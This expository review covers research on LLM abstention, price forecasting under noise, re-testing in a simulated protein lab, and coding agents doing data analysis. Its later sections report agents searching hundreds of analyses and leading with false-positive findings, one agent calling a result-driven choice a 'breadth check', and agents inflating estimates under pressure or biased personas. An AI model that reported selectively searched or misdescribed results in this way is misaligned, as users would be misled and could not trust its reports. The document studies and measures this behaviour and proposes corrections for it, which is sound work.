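Research on declining to answer, usually called abstention, mostly concerns factual questions that a model would get wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. The paper warns against comparing systems on either number alone. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy looks more reliable than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

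Declining some factual questions lowers a model's error rate on the rest, because its confidence helps predict whether it is right. Its confidence can't predict fair coin flips, so if it is asked to call 1,000 flips and declines any 900 of them, it will still get half of the other 100 wrong on average. The reason to decline a coin flip is that a wrong call would do too much harm, or that the user might mistake a guess for knowledge.

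Some test sets include questions about the future. *Knowledge of Knowledge (2023)* has a category for them, with the example "What will be the top performing stock in the year 2030?", and *Don't Just Say "I don't know"! (2024)* has a similar category. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and separates questions with unknown answers, which remain unanswerable even if the user adds details, from questions that more context would settle. The 20 models tested did best on the questions with unknown answers. On one dataset of such questions, they declined almost every time they should have, but on a medical dataset they almost never did.

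Those results may overstate the models' ability, because the wording of a question about the best stock of 2030 makes it obvious that it can't be answered. Tests of agents, which use tools and take actions, are harder. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should not. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and the best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The reasons not to act include missing details, conflicting instructions and failed tools, but not outcomes that depend on chance.

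### Price forecasts with more and more indicators

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 models on such outcomes. The prompt makes the model an analyst's assistant and gives it a client's question, such as whether a share will close higher ten trading days from now. The model can give its "best directional probabilistic call", search the web, or decline by telling the client that no tool or analysis can reliably settle the question. The search tool returns nothing from after the stated date.

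The main test used 40 cases from after the models' training cutoff, half of which ended in a rise. Each case appeared with different amounts of market data. The full panel included technical indicators, statistics traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes. Examples are moving averages and the relative strength index (RSI), which compares recent gains with recent losses.

| Data shown with the question | Chose to answer |
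|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Current price and an earlier price | 14.8% |
| Full panel | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

In a separate test of seven models on 16 cryptocurrency questions, the answer rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

On the usual view of financial markets, past prices contain almost no information about direction over such short periods, so the panel gave the models little reason to make a forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. With the full panel, the models scored 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

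The models did worse than guessing because their forecasts tended to get the direction wrong. When they put the chance of a rise at 55% to 65%, the price rose 35% of the time, and when they put it at 35% to 45%, the price rose 67% of the time. If the outcomes were unpredictable, both figures should have been near 50%. The models mostly followed recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so their 257 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. A few trend reversals among 40 cases could produce this result by chance. If it wasn't chance, prices were partly predictable, and declining to forecast was not the only right response.

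### Invented indicators

Aggarwal then replaced figures in the panel with the same asset's figures from an earlier date. One version replaced six technical indicators, and another replaced every number, including the current price, while keeping the figures consistent with one another. Aggarwal gave each of the 12 models 24 price questions in all four versions.

| Panel | Chose to answer |
|---|---|
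| Short panel | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators invented | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure invented | 36.8% |

The short panel showed the price, its seven-day change, the RSI and a volume ratio, although the paper often calls it "no panel". The experiment therefore measured the effect of a longer display, which was about 12 or 13 percentage points whether the figures were real or invented.

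Aggarwal concludes that models are prompted to answer by the authority of the presentation rather than the information in it. The similar answer rates for real and invented panels are weak evidence for this. The invented figures were plausible and came from the same assets, so the models could not distinguish them from real ones. Even a model that took every number into account would answer about equally often with either panel. The experiment does show that false data can prompt an answer as easily as true data. The low answer rate with another asset's panel also shows that the panel's content affects whether models answer, at least when there is an obvious mismatch.

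### Whether an answer of 50% is a mistake

In all of these figures, a model counts as committed if it chose to answer, whatever probability it gave. Even an answer of 50% counts, although that is the best forecast for a fair coin. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%, so about six in seven of the answers were less than 15 points from 50%.

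The forecasts' average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 points without data to 7.7 with the full panel. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast of 58% for a fair coin scores only about 0.02 bits per flip worse, on average, than a forecast of 50%. Most of these forecasts were therefore small mistakes at worst.

In other tests, a probability is the right response to the same sort of question. The forecasting prompt in *AlphaBet (2026)* asks for a probability, tells the model that its answer will be scored with a proper scoring rule, and warns that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" lose points. A model that followed this advice in Aggarwal's experiment would answer near 50%, which that experiment counts as a failure.

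The measure still matters to a client, because someone who buys shares on a 55% forecast has no real basis for the trade. The prompt also asked for a directional call and offered a clear way to decline. But the results show only that market data make models more willing to predict a direction, which is a less serious fault than becoming sure of one.

The wording of the prompt also affects the size of the effect. Aggarwal reports leaving out phrases such as "50 = coin flip" and an explicit "unknowable" option because they suppressed the effect in pilot runs. Aggarwal, the sole author, chose the questions, the options and the scoring. The raw outputs are public, so others can check the calculations, but only a replication with different wording would show how far the 54.0% depends on those choices.

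### Other subjects and the spread between models

In the same design, a full display also raised the answer rate for cryptocurrency prices, from 9.4% to 34.7%, and for sports matches, from 4.2% to 36.8%. The largest rise was for rain ten days ahead, from 9.1% to 55.7%, but those questions are a poor test because the display included a rain probability from weather models, which have some skill at that range. A model that read "24%" and answered 24% may have been giving the best available forecast. The sports and weather questions also had no recorded outcomes to score against.

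The averages don't show how much behaviour differs. The first numeric column in the table covers the 24 price questions with the full panel of real figures. The other columns combine the cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions.

| Model | Answered, 24 price questions | Answered, three subjects | Searched | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88–100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.5% | 86.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
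| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 70.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4–17% | 48.6% | 29.2% | 19.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 11.1% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.8% | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

On the 24 price questions, three models answered almost regardless of the panel and four never answered, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable output. The panel had a weak effect on two others. Nearly all of the effect came from the three Claude models, which answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether its figures were real or invented. The differences between models don't follow capability, and they don't look like fixed traits either, because Opus and Haiku swapped places when the questions changed.

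### Asking the model to judge first

The models could read the panels. When Aggarwal attached questions such as "is the 14-day RSI above 42.6?" to the same displays, the models never declined one and made a single error in 859 answers. These controls show that the models did not decline everything, but they provide little evidence about whether the models can judge predictability. Every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so a program that searched for that word would have separated them perfectly.

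In a better test, the models were asked to classify the question before they acted. With the full panel, they called it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. After giving that label, with or without a panel, they answered in only 4 of 910 cases. The instruction to classify first cut the overall answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

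Aggarwal takes this to mean that the models can recognise an unpredictable question but don't use that judgment when they decide what to do. This would be a knowing-doing gap like the one in random sampling. The result also resembles that of Ishikawa and colleagues' number-series test, where most models recognised random series far more often once the prompt allowed them to say so. In both tests, however, the added words may have supplied part of the judgment, since asking whether a question is knowable suggests that it might not be.

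*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar gap in reasoning models, which could recognise internally that a problem had no solution but often failed to decline it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a gap of this kind in betting. They first offered seven models a market on a fair coin. If the market price implies a 25% chance of heads, a dollar bet on heads returns $4 half the time, so heads is the better bet. Every model except the small Gemma 2 9B always chose the better side.

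On real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, no model bet in line with its own stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Deferring to the market price doesn't justify this inconsistency. A model that estimates 60% when the market price is 30% might reasonably lower its estimate to 45%, but it should still bet on "yes" because 45% is above the price. The models could act correctly when the prompt specified a fair coin, but became inconsistent when they had to supply the probability themselves.

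On factual questions, the link between confidence and action is stronger. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to decline and then with one. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the internal activations associated with confidence. Raising confidence made the model decline less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect. So models can use uncertainty to decide whether to answer, at least when the uncertainty is about their own knowledge.

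### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also tried to train the behaviour into Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters. The 540 invented training cases mostly involved dice, coins, jars and timers, and none involved shares, cryptocurrencies or weather. Half of the unpredictable cases came with an impressive but useless panel. Matching cases had a panel that settled the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

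On the original 40 price cases, the trained model never chose to answer, whatever data it was given. When it was given only two prices, it chose a web search instead of declining in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search could reveal the outcome.

Aggarwal tested whether the training carried over to other subjects. The score was the percentage of unpredictable questions that the model declined minus the percentage of answerable ones that it declined. A model that declines all the unpredictable questions and no answerable ones scores 100, and one that declines everything or nothing scores 0. Over six training runs, the scores were 62 to 100 for cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 for sports and 75 to 100 for weather. The training data included 24 sports questions, but sports scores stayed at 83 or above in four runs without them.

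A model could get these scores by declining every question about the future, so a further test included answerable questions about the future and unanswerable ones about the present. One question of the first kind was whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and one of the second was whether a covered die that had already been rolled showed at least 6. The model declined none of the first kind and all of the second, though words such as "fair" and "covered" may have helped it.

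A fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing at least 6, and a forecaster should say so, but this test counts declining as the correct response. The training also used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no, so the model learned when to decline but got no practice in stating odds.

The behaviour often broke down under a stricter prompt that asked only for a decision and a probability and also offered a web search. The table gives the scores for cryptocurrency, sports and weather, in that order.

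| Training run | Prompt with room to reason | Prompt with no room to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 100, 100, 83 | 54, 4, −8 |
| Seed 1 | 88, 100, 75 | 83, 100, 88 |
| Seed 2 | 96, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the scores of these runs fell, the model had mostly switched to requesting pointless searches. One run trained without the sports questions did worse, answering all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions with probabilities that averaged 18.5 points from 50%. Accuracy on answerable questions also fell under the strict prompt, from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8%.

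Aggarwal argues that the training works exactly when the format lets the model reason. The drop on answerable questions supports this, since the trained model wrote out its reasoning under the looser prompt but not under the strict one. The original 40 cases, however, don't fit this explanation well. There, the model had to give its decision and probability before its one sentence of reasoning, so that sentence couldn't affect the decision. Yet the model never chose to answer. Letting the model reason probably helps, but something else in the strict prompt must also matter.

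### The winner's curse

Someone running experiments can rarely decline to forecast, because they have to decide what to measure next. Suppose ten candidate drugs are all equally good, and a researcher measures each one once with normally distributed error. The highest of the ten readings will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. That drug will look like the best, although its lead is entirely luck. This exaggeration is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates, from an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two to 2.51 for a hundred.

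A second reading of the winner is unbiased because the researcher did not use it to select the candidate, so the average of the two readings is only 0.77 standard deviations too high.

Real candidates usually differ, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the measurement error has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of a candidate's true value after a reading x is

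m + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) × (x − m),

provided both are normally distributed. When τ and σ are equal, the researcher should expect half of any lead over the average to disappear. This correction needs no new data, but it doesn't change the order of candidates that have one reading each. Finding out whether the leader belongs in first place takes more measurements.

### Sixty measurements in a simulated laboratory

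Each repeated measurement uses resources. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, give the example of an agent deciding whether to test its code before submitting it. They found that agents decide better when prompted to weigh the resources needed to get more information against their uncertainty. In an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between options with random payoffs. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of its past results.

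*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested the choice between measuring new candidates and repeating earlier measurements in Wellocate, a simulated protein laboratory. A candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 possible candidates. Each has a hidden true value of at most 8.76, and only the best 7% are viable. The simulator rejects an order for any other candidate and prompts for a replacement.

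An agent has 15 rounds of four measurements, or 60 in all. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of about 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% of orders for viable candidates fail at random. At the end, the agent names one candidate and receives that candidate's true value as its score. The values come from an artificial set, called the grid, and from real measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. The researchers renamed the letters in the protein data so that models could not answer from memory.

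The shortfall from the best possible score has two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate in the whole space and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it named, and the winner's curse increases this loss. For comparison, a scripted guessing rule tries small changes to its current best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

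| | Re-tests, grid | Final score, grid | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Final score, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 6.09 |

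Both losses in the table are for the grid. All five models scored below the guessing rule there, but the differences were modest because every campaign started from a known candidate worth 6.87. The comparison also slightly favours the rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which setting worked best. On GB1, the differences were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 3.9 different candidates in 60 measurements, and DeepSeek averaged 2.4.

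Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. In 78% of its grid campaigns, the candidate it named had a single reading, so the choice was fully exposed to the winner's curse. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns with the last four measurements used to re-test its leading candidates. This recovered only about 23% of its selection loss, because dozens of candidates had one reading each and four re-tests could check only a few.

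The right amount of re-testing depends on how far apart the best candidates are relative to the noise. On the grid, the ten best span only 0.32 standard deviations of the measurement error, so a single reading often puts them in the wrong order, and the guessing rule does best with one re-test per round. The ten best span 2.95 standard deviations on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ. On both, the rule does best with no planned re-tests, and re-testing starts to help only when the noise is several times larger.

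### Re-testing when there is no noise

The model that spent 94% of its measurements on repeats in the five-model comparison may not have been guarding against noise, since the prompt said nothing about measurement error. To find out whether noise caused the re-testing, Karim and Keon made every reading exact for the three models that re-tested most, under five versions of the prompt. Once the first repeat had returned the same number, further repeats could add no information, but the models still spent between 52% and 97.5% of their measurements on repeats. Removing the noise lowered the share in all 15 combinations of model and prompt, but sometimes by less than one percentage point.

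The models had not been told that the readings were exact, so the researchers ran a separate one-round test. Each model saw a history of earlier measurements and chose four more. The researchers told the models that readings were exact in one version of the test and noisy in another. The table shows how many of the four choices were repeats.

| Model | Told that readings are exact | Told that readings are noisy |
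|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 55.8% | 94.2% |

All three models re-tested far more when noise was present, so they respond to it. But they also repeated measurements that the prompt had just described as exact. A high re-testing share therefore doesn't show that a model has recognised noise. The change in that share when the noise changes is better evidence.

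The penalty for rejected orders doesn't explain the repeats either. When Karim and Keon removed it, all three models still used about 75% or more of their measurements on re-tests. A running summary of past readings changed the share by less than five points, but a list of ten untried candidates lowered it by 18 to 31 points on the grid. On GB1, the same list raised the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek by more than three units each. Much of the apparent caution came from difficulty coming up with new candidates to measure.

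## How data-analysis agents find significance by searching many analyses

A data-analysis agent, a language model that writes and runs code to answer a question about a dataset, can try another analysis in seconds, whereas each extra measurement in the simulated laboratory used up part of a budget. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest link, between more education and fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019).

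A p-value of 0.019 would be moderately good evidence for a correlation chosen in advance. But even a dataset with only ten variables has 45 pairs to test. The link may well be real, but if the data were pure noise and the 45 tests were independent, the smallest p-value would average 1/46, or about 0.022, which is close to 0.019.

### How valid tests add up to a false finding

If an analyst runs k independent tests at the 5% level on data with no effects, the chance of at least one false positive is

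1 − 0.95^k.

If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at a 0.05 threshold is about 54% for 15 independent tests and 98% for 76. Each test can be valid, but the analyst makes an error by reporting the best result as if it were the only one, because a p-value is only valid for a test chosen beforehand.

The number of possible tests grows quickly because the choices multiply. Suppose a trial records nine outcomes at two follow-ups, which gives 18 comparisons between treated and untreated people. Testing everyone, then women, men, parents and non-parents separately, raises this to 90. Running each test with and without controls for people's starting characteristics makes 180, and choices about which participants to exclude or which statistical model to fit would add more. Many of the results are correlated, since someone who has a job after six months probably still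 has one after twelve, so these 180 tests are less likely to produce at least one false positive than 180 independent tests would be.

An analyst can also search without running many tests. Suppose an agent plots the data, sees that women seem to have benefited more than men, and tests only the women. If the men had seemed to benefit more, it would have tested them instead. If the groups are the same size, its false-positive rate is about 10%, the same as if it had run both tests and reported the better one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. It resembles overfitting, except that the analyst fits the data by choosing between analyses instead of adding predictors.

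### Four agents and a trial with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents use this freedom to reach a false finding. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme, with 2,000 participants at four sites and the same nine outcomes and two follow-ups as in the example above. The equations that generated the outcomes did not include the programme, so every true effect was zero.

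According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent was invited to compare outcomes, follow-ups and groups of participants, and asked to discuss the alternatives it had considered. The documentation specified the type of regression, but the agent had to choose the outcome, participants and controls.

| Agent | Led with a significant result | Independent tests that would give this rate | Tests the agent reported running (median) | Led with a significant result and opened with no concrete reason to doubt it |
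|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 76 | 90 | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 41 | 312 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 | 342 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 | 378 | 19% |

The percentages are shares of all usable reports, and the medians cover only the reports that led with a significant result.

The individual tests were sound. Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs that Luna had written for a version of the trial with one real effect and ran them on new datasets with no effects. The programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Nearly all of the excess significant results therefore came from how the agent chose its analysis.

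Luna found a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. Opus reported running about four times as many tests but led with a significant result much less often. In many of its other reports, it had probably found a significant result but led with something else.

The last column better measures how often a reader would be misled. Of the Opus reports that led with a significant result, 54% stated near the top that the finding failed, for instance because it was consistent with chance, compared with 65% for Sonnet, 18% for Sol and 1% for Luna. These figures are approximate because another model judged each report from its first 800 characters, but the gap between the Claude and GPT models is large.

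### Why the agents' own corrections fail

A standard remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The slightly less strict Holm correction does the same to the smallest p-value. Sol and Sonnet applied a correction of this kind to all of their significant lead findings, Opus to 96% and Luna to 58%. However, the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their main result, and they gave it in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports.

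Reporting the corrected p-value more prominently would help, but the corrections are valid only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset. The agents counted only the tests they ran. An agent that stops after its third test because the result looks good would multiply the p-value by three, even though it would have run a fourth test if the third had failed.

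Data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger show how unstable the count of tests is. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Sol for the "most statistically compelling finding" about employment in these data. Sol chose an analysis with a p-value of 0.027 and reported running 26 tests. Its Holm correction for those tests raised the p-value to 0.70.

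On random subsets of the same restaurants, Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests. With the state labels shuffled, it counted from 12 to 1,252. In 25% to 36% of its runs on the subsets, Sol chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, and the runs produced 129 different analyses in total. A valid list would have to include all 129, but correcting for only 38 is enough to raise the p-value to 1. The agent's list was too short to be valid, yet after correcting for the tests on it, the finding was no longer significant.

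These corrections also discard real effects. Sol reported the same analysis in 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment, correcting for 18 tests in 40 trials and making no correction in the other nine. The effect remained significant in 30 of the 49. It remained significant in 39 when Gunsilius and colleagues instead compared each p-value with those from runs that had reported the same analysis on data with no effects.

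### The replay correction

Nobody can rerun a human analyst who has no memory of the first attempt, but anyone can do this with an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use reruns to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on getting a good result. Their selection multiplier for an analysis with p-value p is

λ(p) = Pr(the agent chooses the analysis, given that its p-value is at most p) / Pr(the agent chooses the analysis).

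The corrected p-value is p × λ(p). By Bayes' rule, if there is no effect, this is the probability of getting a p-value of p or lower among the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. The table shows the corrected value of p = 0.01 for three simple ways of choosing an analysis.

| How the agent chooses | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports this analysis | 1 | 0.010 |
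| Reports the smallest of 10 independent p-values | 9.6 | 0.096 |
| Reports this analysis only when its p-value is 0.05 or less | 20 | 0.200 |

The second result equals 1 − 0.99^10, so the method agrees with the usual formula when the list of tests is fixed and the agent always picks the best. The method doesn't need such a list, though, because it estimates the multiplier from the agent's behaviour:

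1. The agent analyses the full dataset, chooses an analysis and saves it as a program that does not repeat the search.
2. Software draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each. A subsample counts as favourable if its p-value is at least as low as the original one, and as unfavourable otherwise.
3. A fresh copy of the agent receives each subsample with the original prompt and carries out its own analysis.
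4. Once the copy has committed to an analysis, it compares its choice with the original. The two match if they use the same statistical model and test the same hypothesis.
5. Let a₁ be the share of matches among favourable subsamples and a₀ the share among unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

In one application, Luna analysed survey data from 46 countries and reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed, with p = 0.0123. The copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The multiplier was 2.42, which raises the p-value to about 0.030, so the result is still significant.

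The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws rows with replacement, so some rows repeat and an agent might notice. In early trials, agents spotted that the documented number of participants did not match the data and spent part of the analysis trying to explain the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore drew rows without replacement and updated the documentation for every subsample.

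With 640 replays per report, the correction lowered the rate of significant results in Luna's reports on the trial with no effects from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, where the researchers had made sure the treatment had no effect, it lowered the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%. The median multiplier in the simulated trial was 19, close to the 20 in the last row of the table, so Luna behaved much like an agent that reports an analysis only when it is significant.

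The 5.1% is 5 of 99 reports, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99, no copy chose the original analysis on any subsample, so the method had nothing to estimate and counted the result as not significant. Excluding those 19 raises the rate to 5 of 80, or 6.3%. That is still far below 98%, but the method kept its error rate down partly by giving no answer in about a fifth of cases.

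### What the correction assumes and costs

The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and judges matches correctly. It also assumes that the rows, or whole groups of rows such as countries, are independent, which rules out most time series and map data. The user must write the prompt before seeing any results, because the replays cannot detect the user's part in the selection if the user reruns the agent with new instructions until a finding appears.

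The hardest assumption to check is that the multiplier from the small subsamples is at least as large as the one for the full data. The simulated trial's subsamples had 200 participants instead of 2,000. A pattern visible among 2,000 people that influences the agent's choice of analysis may disappear among 200. The replays would then underestimate how much the choice depended on the data, and running more of them would not correct the error.

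The agent must also choose the same analysis reasonably often. It is more likely to do so when asked a narrow question than when asked to find something interesting, which could produce a different analysis every time.

Replays are expensive because the agent has to redo its whole search. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a cost of about $1.68 per agent analysis in a similar setting. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400, and 640 would cost about $1,100.

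The correction also misses some real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect on employment after 12 months to the simulated trial and checked how often each method detected it with 240 replays.

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's own p-value | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| +9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

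The agent's findings were nearly always significant even when there was no effect, so its 100% detection rate means little. A method that takes less computation than replay is to let the agent search one half of the data and test its chosen analysis on the other half. Even if the agent always picked the right outcome, halving the sample would lower the power of the test chosen in advance to about 51% and 86% for these two effects. Replay therefore detects about as many real effects as splitting the data would at best. The main advantage of replay is that the agent can use the whole dataset.

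### Neutral requests and pressure

All of these agents were asked for a compelling finding. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) varied the request in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* They gave Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex four published political science datasets whose original analyses had found little or no effect. Their requests combined one of two descriptions of the research with one of four levels of pressure to find a significant result.

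*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that two agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented searching for significance as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many analyses and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater when the research design left more choices open.

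The stable estimates show that agents can report a null result when given a specific question. Gunsilius and colleagues' prompt left the question open, and the agents had 18 outcome measures to choose from.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger test of how pressure affects agents. They ran four models 4,946 times on three datasets, fixing the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. Each prompt gave the agent one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting analyses, and the stronger of them explicitly encouraged p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant).

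Runs supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often under the strongest persona than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, so the instruction to search had much more influence than the stated expectation.

A separate model audited every run and rejected those with invented results or invalid methods. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs under the first three personas and 53% to 57% under the two that sought confirmation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 5% under the neutral persona to 48% under the strongest. Pressure made the analyses worse as well as more favourable. An audit can catch much of this, but the runs that passed still differed by persona.

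People also disagree when they analyse the same data. Bertran and colleagues cite a study in which 29 research teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In another study, 73 teams analysed the same data on immigration and welfare, and their estimates varied widely. These datasets may contain real effects, so neither the human nor the agent results from them give a false-positive rate.

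### Personas that only state a belief

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief alone could bias an agent. Each agent's persona included a short paragraph for or against a position, such as the view that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. Each persona had 20 agents.

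On the immigration question, the estimates of the anti- and pro-immigration agents differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes.

In the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. When simple regressions gave negative estimates, one anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent treated them as possibly distorted by differences between countries and added controls. The gap between the groups grew over the ten rounds, and again when each agent chose its final model.

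Readers of the finished reports would have had trouble seeing the bias. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the 160 analyses across four research questions. In a sample of 40 analyses, 78% passed review by at least two of three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics. These reviews checked whether each analysis was reasonable, so they provide little evidence about why the agent chose it.

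Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with newer models. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are statistically significant.

| Agent | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result | Average z, anti minus pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
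| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | none | none | +0.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | none | none | +0.2 |

The effect of the personas disappeared within about a generation of models. Luna resisted the personas but still searched for significance, and it led with a significant result in 98% of the trials with no effects.

Luna's immigration analysis shows selection for a strong result separately from selection for the result the requester wanted. A team that wanted more open immigration asked for the most compelling finding. Luna tested six outcomes, all with negative estimates, and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", the opposite of what the team would have liked. It made the same choice in 13 of 20 further runs with this prompt and in 11 of 20 runs for a team that wanted less immigration. Luna described the tests in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the multiplier of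 2.42 shows that the results influenced its choice.

Miao and colleagues propose a different safeguard, the m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that other agents tried on the same data. Luna's immigration finding had an m-value of 0.23, so it was not unusual. The m-value detects outliers, such as the work of one biased analyst among many neutral ones. If every agent favours significant results, a result selected for its significance will look normal.

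### Mistaking noise for signal or complying with a request

An agent may lead with a false positive because it mistakes the result for a real effect. It may also have judged the result to be probably noise and reported it because the user asked for a finding. The first agent needs better statistical judgment, while the second needs permission to report that it found no effect.

Balani and Panda gave a model a finished table of statistics to separate reading results from searching for them. The model could not run further tests, so it could mislead only by misdescribing the results it had. One table showed a clear null result from an adequately large sample. They prompted the model to be "highly persuasive in presenting the strongest possible positive interpretation". Its tone became more positive in 27 of 30 responses, but another model acting as judge found that none of them misstated the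 result.

This suggests that models can recognise a null result, and that the false findings come from the search. But the table covered only a few comparisons, and its p-values were far from significant. The model never had to judge a p-value of 0.02 that was the lowest of 300, which is the harder task the agents faced.

Asking for scepticism instead doesn't solve the problem. When the table showed a strong, real effect and the prompt demanded brutal criticism, the judge found unjustified doubt about the effect in 29 of 30 responses.

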